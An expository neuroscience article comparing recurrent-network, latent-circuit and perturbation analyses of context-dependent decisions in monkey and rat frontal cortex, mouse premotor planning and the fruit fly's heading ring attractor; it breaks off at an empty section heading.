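An animal can respond to one feature of a stimulus, ignore another, and swap the two when the rules change. Since 2013, neuroscientists have used trained networks, fitted models and a new behavioural task to find out how the frontal cortex does this. Three teams analysed recordings from the same two monkeys and reached different conclusions about the mechanism.

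### The irrelevant signal in the monkey's cortex

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaques to judge either the motion or the colour of moving dots. The dots drifted mostly in one of two directions and were mostly red or mostly green. A cue indicated which feature to judge, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The strength of each feature varied independently from trial to trial, and motion and colour often corresponded to different targets. Both monkeys based their choices largely on the relevant feature.

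The team recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. They recorded most of these in separate sessions and combined them into one population. Single neurons responded to mixtures of choice, motion, colour and context, so the team used regression to find four directions in the population's activity space, one for each variable. As the monkey decided, the activity moved gradually along the choice direction.

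According to the usual explanation, called early selection, the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. The recordings didn't fit this. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore pushed the activity further along the motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength did, yet only the relevant motion had a large effect on choices. Mante and colleagues also considered two mechanisms in which the motion signal overlaps with the choice axis only when motion is relevant, either because the signal changes direction or because the choice axis does. They rejected both, because the axes had about the same direction in the two contexts. (The exception was colour in the second monkey. Its signal closely resembled a choice signal, so they could neither accept nor reject early selection there.)

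So the same input seemed to move the activity along the same choice axis in one context but not in the other.

### The line attractor and the selection vector

To find out how this could happen, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a version of the task. The network always received both features at full strength, along with a signal indicating the context. The network's population activity resembled the monkeys', except that the motion and colour signals in the monkeys faded before the stimulus ended.

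A fixed-point analysis revealed a row of nearly stable states in each context, with a fully stable state at each end, one for each choice. Such a row is an approximate line attractor, and the network's position along it stores the evidence so far. The team then placed the network at a point on the line and gave it a brief pulse of motion, which pushed the state off the line. At first, the pulse moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. As the state relaxed back to the line, it moved further along if motion was relevant and returned to where it had started if it wasn't.

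A short calculation shows what determines the end point. Near a fixed point, the displacement $r$ approximately follows $\dot r = Mr$, where the matrix $M$ has one eigenvalue of zero and the others have negative real parts. The right eigenvector $\rho$ for the zero eigenvalue points along the line. Since $M\rho = 0$, a displacement along the line persists. The left eigenvector $s$ satisfies $s^\top M = 0$, and we can scale it so that $s\cdot\rho = 1$. During the relaxation,

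$$\frac{d}{dt}(s\cdot r) = s^\top M r = 0,$$

so $s \cdot r$ never changes. Just after an input pulse $i$, the displacement is $r = i$ and this quantity equals $s\cdot i$. Once the state is back on the line, at $r = a\rho$, the same quantity equals $a$. The pulse has therefore moved the decision by

$$a = s\cdot i.$$

Mante and colleagues call $s$ the selection vector. In their network, its direction changed with the context so that it lined up with the relevant input and was at right angles to the irrelevant one. They proposed that the prefrontal cortex works the same way, selecting and accumulating evidence in a single circuit. But they could calculate the selection vector only in the network, and their evidence that the monkeys used the same mechanism was the resemblance between the network's averaged trajectories and the monkeys'.

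### Three ways to change the effect of a pulse

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, showed that turning the selection vector is one of three ways to do the task. They assumed that the choice axis is a line attractor with the same direction in both contexts. A network can then do the task if a pulse moves the decision further when it is relevant ($R$) than when it is irrelevant ($I$):

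$$\Delta(s\cdot i) = s_R\cdot i_R - s_I\cdot i_I > 0.$$

Let $\Delta$ stand for the difference between the contexts and a bar for their average. Multiplying out confirms that

$$\Delta(s\cdot i) = \Delta s\cdot\bar i + \bar s\cdot\Delta i,$$

because the mixed terms cancel. The change in the input, $\Delta i$, has a part parallel to the choice axis and a part perpendicular to it, which gives three terms:

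$$\Delta(s\cdot i) = \underbrace{\Delta s\cdot\bar i}_{\text{selection-vector}} + \underbrace{\bar s\cdot\Delta i_{\parallel}}_{\text{direct input}} + \underbrace{\bar s\cdot\Delta i_{\perp}}_{\text{indirect input}}.$$

In selection-vector modulation, the context changes the recurrent dynamics, so the state settles in a different place after the same push from the input. In direct input modulation, the context changes how far the input pushes the state along the choice axis. In indirect input modulation, the context changes how far the input pushes the state in some other direction, and the recurrent dynamics convert that push into movement along the choice axis.

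Two dimensions are enough to show all three. Let the choice axis be $\rho = (1,0)$. The scaling $s\cdot\rho=1$ then requires the first entry of $s$ to be 1. When the feature is relevant, let $i = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $s = (1,1)$, so a pulse moves the decision by 1. Each mechanism reduces this to 0 in the irrelevant context by changing one thing:

| Mechanism | Irrelevant $s$ | Irrelevant $i$ | Position on the choice axis just after the pulse (relevant, irrelevant) | Final position (relevant, irrelevant) |
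|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-vector modulation | $(1,-1)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Direct input modulation | $(1,1)$ | $(-0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Indirect input modulation | $(1,1)$ | $(0.5, -0.5)$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

In the first row, $\Delta s = (0,2)$ and $\bar i = (0.5,0.5)$, so the first term of the decomposition is 1 and the other two are 0. In the second row, $\Delta i = (1,0)$, and in the third, $\Delta i = (0,1)$. Each has a dot product of 1 with $\bar s = (1,1)$.

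The mechanisms differ in when the two contexts separate on the choice axis. If displacements off the line decay as $e^{-t/\tau}$, the gap between contexts is 1 from the start under direct input modulation, while under the other two mechanisms it is $1-e^{-t/\tau}$, which rises from 0 toward 1.

The mechanisms also differ in where context could act. Selection-vector modulation requires context to act on the circuit that makes the decision. Input modulation could take place in sensory areas, or on the way from them to the frontal cortex.

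A stable motion axis doesn't rule out input modulation, as adding a third dimension shows. Suppose every pulse also pushes the state by 5 along a third axis, and the third entry of $s$ is 0. Under indirect modulation, the input changes from $(0.5, 0.5, 5)$ to $(0.5, -0.5, 5)$. Its strength stays the same and its direction turns by only 11 degrees, but its effect on the decision drops from 1 to 0. An experimenter looking at averaged activity would probably conclude that the context doesn't change the input.

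### How the choice of network limits the answer

Real networks can mix the three mechanisms, and Pagan and colleagues plot each network as a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure cases. They trained 1,000 recurrent networks of 100 units, starting each from different random weights. Most were near the corner for selection-vector modulation, which seemed to confirm the 2013 result.

The original analysis could not have given any other answer, though. Each unit in such a network has a total input and a firing rate, and the rate is a nonlinear function of the input. Mante and colleagues described the network's state by the total inputs. A stimulus always enters those with the same weights, so its direction can't change with the context. Pagan and colleagues used firing rates instead, which near a fixed point follow

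$$\tau\dot r = -r + DWr + Di_0,$$

where $W$ holds the recurrent connections and $i_0$ is the raw input. The diagonal matrix $D$ holds each unit's gain, meaning how much its rate changes when its input changes a little. The context moves the fixed point and therefore changes the gains, and these affect both the recurrent dynamics and the effective input $i = Di_0$.

A two-unit circuit shows the difference between describing activity by firing rates and by total inputs. A sensory unit excites a choice unit with weight 1, and the choice unit excites itself with weight 1, just enough to hold its activity. The context sets the sensory unit's gain $d$ to 1 or 0. With the choice unit listed first, the firing-rate description has an effective input of $(0,d)$ and a selection vector that is always $(1,1)$, so the mechanism is pure indirect input modulation. In terms of total inputs, the input is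 always $(0,1)$ and the selection vector is $(1,d)$, so the mechanism is pure selection-vector modulation. In both descriptions, a pulse moves the decision by $d$. The name of the mechanism depends partly on the coordinates, much as the inhibitory connection did in the linear circuits with identical outputs. Because electrodes record spikes, the firing-rate description is the natural one to compare with data.

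Pagan and colleagues also used the decomposition to build networks that training hadn't found. They took a trained network and replaced only the stimulus input weights. The fixed points exist without a stimulus, so this change doesn't move them, and the gains and selection vectors stay the same. Each of the three terms is then a weighted sum of the new input weights, so linear algebra can be used to find weights that produce any mixture of the terms and also ensure that an irrelevant pulse has no effect.

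Networks from all over the triangle performed the task, and their averaged trajectories all resembled the monkeys'. The resemblance that had supported selection-vector modulation therefore supports every other mixture equally well.

Ordinary training favours selection-vector modulation, but some networks have the opposite bias. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, studied networks whose connection matrix has rank one, $W = mn^\top/N$, where $m$ and $n$ are patterns across the $N$ units. These networks can learn the task, but only with input modulation. In firing-rate coordinates the selection vector has to satisfy

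$$s^\top = s^\top DW = \frac{s^\top Dm}{N}\,n^\top.$$

The fraction is a number, so $s$ points along $n$ whatever the gains are. The connections fix $n$, so the context can't change its direction. The context can still change the gains, and with them the effective input.

Selection-vector modulation needs an intermediate step, and therefore a connection matrix of higher rank. Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three network in which each feature first drives an intermediate pattern of activity, which then drives the decision. In general, the total strength of the route from input to decision is

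$$E = E_{\text{in}\to\text{dec}} + E_{\text{in}\to\text{mid}}\,E_{\text{mid}\to\text{dec}}.$$

Context acts through input modulation if it changes either of the links that start at the input, and through selection-vector modulation if it changes the last link. In the rank-three network, the first link had about the same strength in every context, while the last link was strong when the feature was relevant and close to zero when it wasn't. The corresponding selection vector is $n_{\text{dec}} + E_{\text{mid}\to\text{dec}}\,n_{\text{mid}}$, where each $n$ is the pattern that reads information into that stage, so the vector changes direction when the last link changes.

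The rank-one and rank-three networks also had similar averaged trajectories. A rank-one network cannot implement selection-vector modulation, so fitting one to recordings rules out that mechanism in advance, however good the fit.

### Measuring the response to a pulse in rats

Since the mechanisms differ in how a pulse takes effect, Pagan and colleagues designed an experiment with pulses of sound. Rats heard 1.3 seconds of very short tones, about 40 per second, each coming from the left or the right and either low or high in pitch. In some blocks of trials, the rat had to turn towards the side with more tones. In others, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. The tones came at random times that the experimenters knew exactly. An automated procedure trained most rats in two to five months.

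The team recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats. The choice axes in the two contexts differed by only 1.6 degrees on average, as the theory assumes. (Another group has reported a choice axis that rotates between tasks, in the monkey parietal cortex. The decomposition then has four terms instead of three.)

The rats' activity looked much like the monkeys' when analysed the same way. The team then used regression to estimate how the population responds to a single pulse, projected the response onto the choice axis, and subtracted the response to an irrelevant pulse from the response to a relevant one. They had already tried this on their engineered networks, where they knew the share of direct input modulation, and found that the slope of the resulting curve was a good guide to that share. A flat curve meant a large share, and a rising curve meant a small one.

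The rats solved the task in different ways. Some curves were flat and others rose steeply, and a rat's slope for location didn't predict its slope for frequency.

The theory also predicts how these differences should affect behaviour. Suppose a rat commits to a choice when the tones end, and displacements decay with a time constant of 0.3 seconds. With a slow mechanism, the difference between contexts in a tone's effect has reached 96 percent of its final size by the time of the choice if the tone came one second before the end, but only 28 percent if it came 0.1 seconds before. Context should therefore matter less for late tones than for early ones, whereas with direct input modulation it should matter equally for both.

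Pagan and colleagues used the rats' choices to estimate how much weight the animals gave to tones at each moment. They used tones from the first half of the stimulus for the neural measure and tones from the second half for the behavioural one, so that shared data couldn't make the two correlate. The slopes had a correlation of −0.73 ($p < 0.01$) across 14 pairs of measurements, two from each rat. A negative correlation was predicted because a difference that grows after each pulse should shrink towards the end of the stimulus. The correlation for location or frequency alone was −0.71, but with seven rats that is only suggestive ($p < 0.1$).

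This is much better evidence than similar-looking trajectories, because the theory predicted a link between two measurements that aren't obviously related. Seven rats is still a small sample for a claim about individual differences, and the two measurements from each rat aren't independent. Behaviour alone varied similarly across 18 rats.

The experiment can't separate selection-vector modulation from indirect input modulation. In the two-dimensional example both have the same curve, $1-e^{-t/\tau}$, and in real data both rise slowly. That leaves open whether the switch is in the frontal cortex or before it. Settling this would require estimating the selection vector in each context, which Pagan and colleagues suggest doing by recording many neurons at once and fitting a model such as LFADS. Very fast recurrent dynamics could also look like direct input modulation, since the analysis can't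 resolve changes within 20 milliseconds. Pagan and colleagues consider this unlikely in most rats because the measured speeds varied smoothly from animal to animal.

### A small circuit inferred from the monkey data

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, went back to the monkey recordings with a different kind of model. Regression finds directions in which activity correlates with motion or colour, but it doesn't say how the variables affect one another. Their latent circuit model requires a small recurrent circuit to generate the activity and do the task:

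$$y = Qx, \qquad \dot x = -x + f(w_{\text{rec}}x + w_{\text{in}}u), \qquad z = w_{\text{out}}x.$$

Here $y$ is the activity of the recorded neurons, $x$ the activity of the circuit's nodes, $u$ the task inputs, $z$ the choice, and $f$ a ReLU. The circuit has eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. Each column of $Q$ is the activity pattern across the whole population that corresponds to one node, and the columns are perpendicular and have length 1. Fitting adjusts $Q$ and all the connections to reduce the error in both the neural activity and the choice.

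The first test of the method used a trained network of 50 units, where the inferred mechanism could be checked. The fitted circuit explained 96 percent of the variance in activity on new trials, and its connections were easy to interpret. Motion and colour nodes excited the matching choice nodes, and each context node inhibited the sensory nodes for the feature to be ignored in that context.

They then made two further checks. If the small circuit really exists inside the network, the network's connections $W_{\text{rec}}$ should satisfy

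$$Q^\top W_{\text{rec}}\,Q \approx w_{\text{rec}}.$$

The two sides had a correlation of 0.89, even though the fit had not used $W_{\text{rec}}$. The second check was to change the connections. A change to the link from node $j$ to node $i$ corresponds to adding a multiple of $q_iq_j^\top$ to $W_{\text{rec}}$, where $q_i$ is column $i$ of $Q$. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes in this way made colour begin to influence the full network's choices on motion trials, as the small circuit predicted.

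When the analysis was repeated on 200 networks, the best fits to any one network had nearly the same connections, with an average correlation of 0.98. The networks fell into three groups, two of which represented the stimuli for one side more strongly than those for the other. All three groups inhibited the irrelevant feature.

In the monkeys, the fitted model again included inhibition from the context nodes, and the irrelevant motion and colour signals were significantly suppressed. Within the eight-dimensional subspace identified by the model, the circuit explained 88 percent of the variance in one monkey and 76 percent in the other. But that subspace contained only 11 and 7 percent of the total variance in the neurons' responses. The model therefore describes a small part of what these neurons do, though possibly the part that matters for this task.

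Earlier analyses of the same data had found little suppression. To find out why, Langdon and Engel refitted the model with the recurrent connections set to zero, so that the nodes could not affect one another. The refitted model gave different directions, in which the irrelevant signals were much less suppressed. Those directions accounted for only 0.6 and 1.1 percent of the variance.

The recordings therefore contain both kinds of signal. In the three-dimensional example above, a decoder trained to report the stimulus would rely mostly on the third axis, where the signal is strong and never changes, even though that axis does not affect the decision. The same thing happened in one of the trained networks, where a linear decoder found a motion signal that was as strong on colour trials as on motion trials. Stimulating the network along the decoder's axis hardly affected its choices, but equally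 strong stimulation along the latent circuit's motion axis shifted them.

Langdon and Engel had no stimulation data from the monkeys, so they analysed the monkeys' errors. If errors occur because suppression fails, the irrelevant signal should be stronger on error trials than on correct ones. They found this difference in both monkeys and both contexts on trials where motion and colour pointed to different targets. The result links the signal to the monkeys' choices, but it is weaker evidence for inhibition, because a chance increase in the irrelevant signal on its way to the prefrontal cortex could also cause errors and produce the same difference.

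The model's form raises a similar doubt, because the model receives the same motion and colour inputs in both contexts. If attention had already weakened the irrelevant feature's signal in sensory areas, the fitted model could have reproduced this only through the circuit's own connections, most simply as inhibition from a context node.

Pagan and colleagues place an idealised version of this circuit at the indirect input modulation corner of their triangle, and the 2013 network at the selection-vector modulation corner. Langdon and Engel also found a selection vector in their networks, and regard it as a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. The two-unit circuit shows how both descriptions can be right. Inhibition that silences a sensory unit sets its gain to zero, which changes the effective input if we describe the circuit by firing rates, and the selection vector if we describe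 it by total inputs.

### What the new analysis, model and experiment each added

A third study of the monkey data, *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024), shows that those recordings do little to distinguish the possible mechanisms. It fitted linear dynamical systems with 16 to 18 hidden variables. A version in which context could change the recurrent dynamics but not the inputs fitted about as well as one in which it could change the inputs but not the dynamics. A version in which context could change only the starting state did much worse.

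The version with changing inputs needed them to change only modestly. The motion input was 38 percent weaker when it was irrelevant than when it was relevant, the colour input was 22 percent weaker, and their directions turned by roughly 25 to 35 degrees. Some studies of attention have measured effects of this size in sensory areas. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also fitted both versions to a trained network whose inputs they knew to be fixed, and again both fitted equally well. The version with changing inputs, which was wrong for this network, needed an exceptionally large number of hidden variables to fit it, but neither version needed so many for the monkey data.

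The new analysis by Pagan and colleagues rightly made the question harder. It showed that the favoured mechanism was one of a range of possibilities, and that the evidence for it had come partly from the training procedure and partly from the choice of coordinates. The latent circuit model added a specific hypothesis about which cortical signals drive the choice, and a reason why a decoder might miss them. Only the new experiment distinguished between individual animals, and it did so on one of the two questions, how quickly context takes effect.

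The monkey experiments might have shown whether context acts on the recurrent dynamics or on the inputs if the experimenters had perturbed the neural activity as well as recording it. In simulations by Soldado-Magraner and colleagues, a brief perturbation of the population's activity along some directions grew before fading if context acted on the recurrent dynamics, but faded without growing if context acted on the inputs.

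## Using perturbations and wiring diagrams to choose between candidates

Perturbing a circuit can separate two mechanisms that fit the same recordings, but only if the mechanisms predict different results for that perturbation.

### Designing a perturbation

Take two circuits of five neurons. In the first, a feedforward chain, each neuron passes its activity to the next at every step, and the last neuron's activity disappears. In the second, a line attractor, every neuron sends a fifth of its activity to each of the five neurons, itself included, so the total never changes. The experimenter can record only the total, and ordinary input arrives at neuron 1. Each circuit predicts the following total three steps after a pulse of size 1:

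| Where the pulse arrives | Chain | Line attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 5 | 0 | 1 |

Stimulating neuron 1 imitates the ordinary input, so no number of trials would distinguish the circuits. Stimulating neuron 5 distinguishes them easily, unless the noise is much larger than the pulse. The general procedure is to write down what each candidate predicts for every practical perturbation, then choose the perturbation for which the predictions differ most relative to the noise. The predictions should be more specific than "the animal will do worse", since nearly every candidate predicts that.

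### Silencing one hemisphere or both

*Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) studied how mice remember a planned movement. A mouse uses its whiskers to locate a pole, waits a second or two, and then licks left or right for water. During the wait, neurons in both halves of the premotor cortex fire in a way that predicts which side the mouse will lick.

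Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, list three accounts of this activity. Each hemisphere may hold the plan through its own recurrent connections, the two may hold it redundantly, or they may depend on each other. The accounts predict different results if the experimenter briefly silences one hemisphere. (Redundancy here includes a connection through which one hemisphere can restore the other.)

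| Account | Does the silenced hemisphere get the plan back? | Does the other hemisphere keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each hemisphere works alone | No | Yes |
| Each hemisphere needs the other | No | No |
| Redundant and connected | Yes | Yes |

Li and colleagues used light to silence the premotor cortex in one hemisphere, and its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both hemispheres, the difference in activity between left and right plans did not return. None of the three accounts predicts recovery after both are silenced, so the second experiment mainly tests a fourth possibility, that the premotor cortex copies the plan from another region. The result is evidence against a region that keeps the plan without premotor input, but a region that relies on that input could have lost the plan too.

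The researchers also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. Each hemisphere could still hold a plan by itself. But according to Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016), a silenced hemisphere no longer recovered, as the redundant account predicts.

Existing models also failed to reproduce the recovery. In those models, activity resumed where it had left off and stayed behind schedule, whereas the real activity caught up. Suppose activity in each hemisphere climbs by 1 unit per second for two seconds, but the experimenter holds one hemisphere at zero for the first second. If that hemisphere then simply resumes climbing, it reaches 1 instead of 2. If the other hemisphere also pulls it up, at a rate of five times the gap between them per second, the gap shrinks from 1 to $e^{-5}$ and it reaches 1.99.

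Janelia Research Campus reports that all the older models worked once the researchers rewrote them as two redundant, connected modules. The experiments therefore showed how the hemispheres cooperate, but not which of those models describes the circuit inside each hemisphere.

The connection between the hemispheres raises another problem. If the two hemispheres in the example influence each other equally, both end at 1.5, because the silenced one pulls the healthy one down. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both hemispheres at once and concluded that the strength of the interaction depends on the state of the activity, so a healthy hemisphere can remain unaffected by a disturbed one.

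They also found that the answer varied between mice. In some, each hemisphere kept the plan while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere abolished the plan in the right, but silencing the right did not abolish it in the left. The better the undisturbed hemisphere kept the plan, the better the silenced one recovered. On average the mice chose correctly in 77.3 percent of trials with one hemisphere silenced, compared with 83.9 percent normally, so average behaviour alone would not have revealed the difference in organisation.

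### When silencing misleads

Silencing a brain area can ruin a behaviour even if the area doesn't perform the computation behind it. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex. The rats' performance collapsed, and briefly stimulating the same area with light also disrupted it.

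According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, researchers accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy that area permanently. Ten days later, the rat performed the task as well as before, without having practised. Rats in an earlier study had also kept the skill after motor cortex lesions.

Otchy and colleagues looked for the reason in zebra finches, whose song circuit is better known. An area called Nif excites HVC, an area that researchers believe generates the timing of the song. Five birds with permanent damage to Nif on both sides sang normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery. Five others received muscimol in Nif and sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC. The same dose placed above Nif, closer to HVC,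 had no effect, so the drug leaking into HVC did not cause the change.

The team then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds with the most complete lesions, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped immediately and recovered over several hours. By the second day, the song and the average pattern of HVC activity during it were back to normal.

They propose that HVC neurons adjust to the lost input. Suppose a neuron needs an input of 10 to fire, and usually gets 8 from the preceding neuron in a chain and 4 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 8, so the chain stops there. If its threshold then falls to 7, the chain works again without the bird relearning anything. In simulations, lowering the threshold, raising the neuron's sensitivity to input and strengthening its synapses all restored the song in much the same way, so we can't tell from the recovery which of these happens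 in the bird.

Permanent lesions can mislead in the opposite direction. *Methods matter* describes the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each trigger rapid eye movements. Losing one of these areas causes only temporary difficulty, but losing both causes a lasting deficit. Someone who tried only single lesions might conclude that neither area matters. *What can we learn from inactivation studies* points out a practical trade-off in how much tissue to silence. Silencing a larger region risks affecting its neighbours, while silencing a smaller one may leave enough tissue to perform the function.

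Hu and colleagues describe the underlying mistake as confusing causal relevance with causal role. Li and colleagues' experiment was less vulnerable to it because they tested predictions about activity in the silenced area itself, including when it would return. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, propose a much stricter standard, under which an investigator who claims to understand a circuit should be able to name the smallest set of changes that would make it do something else. They prove that no algorithm can find this set for every circuit, although it is possible for some simple ones.

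### Stimulation and hidden variables

Stimulation can also help someone who is fitting a model with hidden variables. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle and colleagues studied models of the form

$$x_{t+1} = m_t \odot g(x_t) + Bu_t + \epsilon_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the hidden state, $g$ the rule by which it changes, $u_t$ the stimulation and $\epsilon_t$ noise. The matrix $B$ specifies which hidden variables each stimulation reaches. The list $m_t$ has a 0 for every variable that the stimulation reaches and a 1 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Stimulating a variable therefore cuts it off from its own past and from the other variables for that step, which is called a hard intervention.

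Without stimulation, the recordings determine the hidden state only up to an invertible linear change of coordinates and a shift. Even this requires that different hidden states always produce different expected activity, that the functions are smooth, that the noise in the hidden state is Gaussian with constant covariance, and that $g$ preserves all dimensions near at least one state.

Stimulation rules out most of the remaining candidates. Suppose the true variables are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a rival model uses $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_2$. Stimulating $x_1$ changes $z_1$ but not $z_2$, so the rival model predicts that $z_1$ no longer depends on the past. But $z_1$ includes $x_2$, which still depends on the past, so the data contradict the rival model.

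This works for every pair of hidden variables only if some stimulation reaches one of them and not the other. The hidden state must also be able to take any value in each stimulation condition. Tolle and colleagues proved that the hidden variables are then identifiable up to permutation, scaling and shift, so the investigator can learn which variables influence which, but not their order, units or zero points. Each variable needs its own pattern of being reached or missed across conditions, so three conditions can separate at most eight variables.

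In simulations, Tolle and colleagues applied the method to three models of decision-making that can produce the same recordings when there is no stimulation: a point attractor, a line attractor and a system with two stable states. A nonlinear model fitted to data with stimulation recovered the dynamics of all three. A linear model recovered the first two but merged the two stable states of the third into one.

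The real data came from one macaque, stimulated in 685 trials at 12 sites in the prefrontal cortex, and one person with epilepsy, recorded with electrodes at 99 points. In both, the nonlinear model predicted responses to stimulation better than the linear one. For a site in the person's brain that was not stimulated in the training data, the nonlinear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the measured responses, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. That site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training, and the theorem doesn't cover new sites.

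These results support the model as a predictor, but nobody knows the true hidden variables in either brain. The theorem also requires that a variable be cut off from its past, and electrical stimulation may not do this. In simulations, the method tolerated some departure from this assumption.

The simulations also suggest that using more stimulation pulses helps, as does varying their strength and, to a lesser extent, their timing. A common measure of fit, how well a model reconstructs activity it has already seen, stayed near its maximum even when the model's hidden variables were wrong. How well the model predicted a whole trial from its starting state was a much better guide to whether those variables were right.

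An experimenter can save time by choosing each stimulation based on the previous responses. In *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics*, Müller, Hennig and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated linear networks of 100 neurons with three hidden dimensions. After each response, their program refitted the connections and stimulated along one of the three main left eigenvectors of the fitted matrix. Each of these eigenvectors shows which inputs will drive one pattern of activity, like the selection vector in the decision task.

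When the dynamics were strongly feedforward, 19 such stimulations gave as accurate an estimate as 1,000 random ones. A fitted model can wrongly show a line attractor in a circuit with these dynamics. However, Müller and colleagues assumed that they could stimulate any combination of neurons and record every neuron, and they used the true three-dimensional subspace when scoring the estimates.

### Learning as a perturbation

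Teaching an animal something new also changes its circuit, without drugs or electrodes. The network with one hidden unit shows why this can be informative. Its weights $(w_1, w_2)$ could be $(1, 4)$ or $(2, 2)$, and its output is the same because only the product matters. Now suppose that the target changes, which creates an error $e$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so the product changes at the rate

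$$\frac{d(w_2w_1)}{dt} = -e\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

The sum of squares is 17 in the first network and 8 in the second, so the first begins learning about twice as fast.

Ger and Barak (2026) worked this out for recurrent networks in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*. In the simplest case, the connections consist of four patterns across the neurons: one for the input, two for the recurrent connections and one for the readout. Four of the overlaps between these patterns determine the network's output. Six other quantities, including the lengths of the patterns, affect how the network learns but not its output.

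Ger and Barak built two networks that differed only in those six quantities. The networks produced the same output, and adding noise to the input did not distinguish them. Once training started, their outputs diverged, and one network's error stayed on a plateau that the other's never reached. Recording every neuron could reveal some of the differences, because a longer recurrent pattern can make the neurons' responses larger. It would not reveal the length of the readout pattern, which does not affect the neurons' activity.

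To use this on an animal, an experimenter would need to know the animal's learning rule. Ger and Barak's networks learned by gradient descent, and a different rule acting on the same connections could produce a different learning curve.

### The fly's heading circuit

The heading circuit of the fruit fly is the best example of a mechanism that theorists proposed from tuning and experimenters later tested with both stimulation and wiring. The idea came from mammals. Each head direction cell fires most when the animal's head points one way, and it can keep firing in the dark. To explain this, theorists proposed a ring attractor, in which neurons form an imaginary ring in the order of their preferred headings. In a simple version, the connection between neurons with preferred headings $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ is

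$$w_{ij} = -w_0 + w_1\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j), \qquad w_1 > w_0 > 0.$$

Neurons that prefer similar headings excite each other, and those that prefer opposite headings inhibit each other, so activity gathers into a single bump. Because the connection weights depend only on the difference between preferred headings, a ring that can sustain a bump at one neuron can sustain the same bump at any other. The bump's position can therefore store the heading.

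In mammals the cells are spread over several brain regions, and *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that nobody has been able to measure the pattern of connections between them. In the fly, the corresponding neurons, called E-PG or compass neurons, send branches to the ellipsoid body, which is physically a ring. Neighbouring neurons there prefer neighbouring headings, as *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* describes.

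Seelig and Jayaraman imaged these neurons while a head-fixed fly walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a display that moved as it turned. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes a bump of activity covering five or six of the ring's 16 wedges. The bump followed the fly's turns, even in darkness, and stayed in place when the fly stood still. When two landmarks competed, the bump locked onto one and occasionally switched to the other. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists this behavior among the signs of a ring attractor.

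A ring that displayed a heading calculated elsewhere could also do much of this. The theory's riskier prediction is that the ring can hold only one bump, so creating a second one through stimulation should extinguish the first, and the new bump should then persist by itself. Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used light to create an artificial bump, which replaced the natural one and which the circuit maintained afterwards.

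The circuit also has to move the bump when the fly turns. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* attributes this to a second group, the P-EN neurons, which carry signals about turning. They work like the conjunctive cells in the attractor model of grid cells. One set excites the next wedge clockwise from the bump, and another excites the next wedge anticlockwise. A turn strengthens one of the two sets.

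The first models of this circuit assumed part of its wiring. For example, *The head direction circuit of two insect species* mostly inferred synapses from places where the ends of two neurons overlapped under a light microscope. Stimulating one cell type while recording from another gives better evidence, but can't easily distinguish a direct connection from one that passes through other neurons. *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex* confirmed that P-EN neurons excite compass neurons, but suggested that a reported connection from compass neurons back to P-EN neurons might pass through a third type, the Δ7 neurons.

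A connectome, a map of the individual synapses between neurons, then let researchers check the whole ring. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* found recurrent connections among the expected cell types, in the same pattern all the way around, as the theory requires. It also found two types of neuron at the edges of the network that may join its ends into a continuous ring.

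The theory was decades old when the connectome appeared, so nobody had fitted it to the wiring. But the wiring did not settle which neurons supply the ring-wide inhibition that the bump needs. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* compares two kinds of model based on the connectome, one in which ring neurons supply this inhibition and another in which Δ7 neurons do. Silencing each type of neuron in turn would be the obvious test, though both may contribute.

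### Models constrained by wiring

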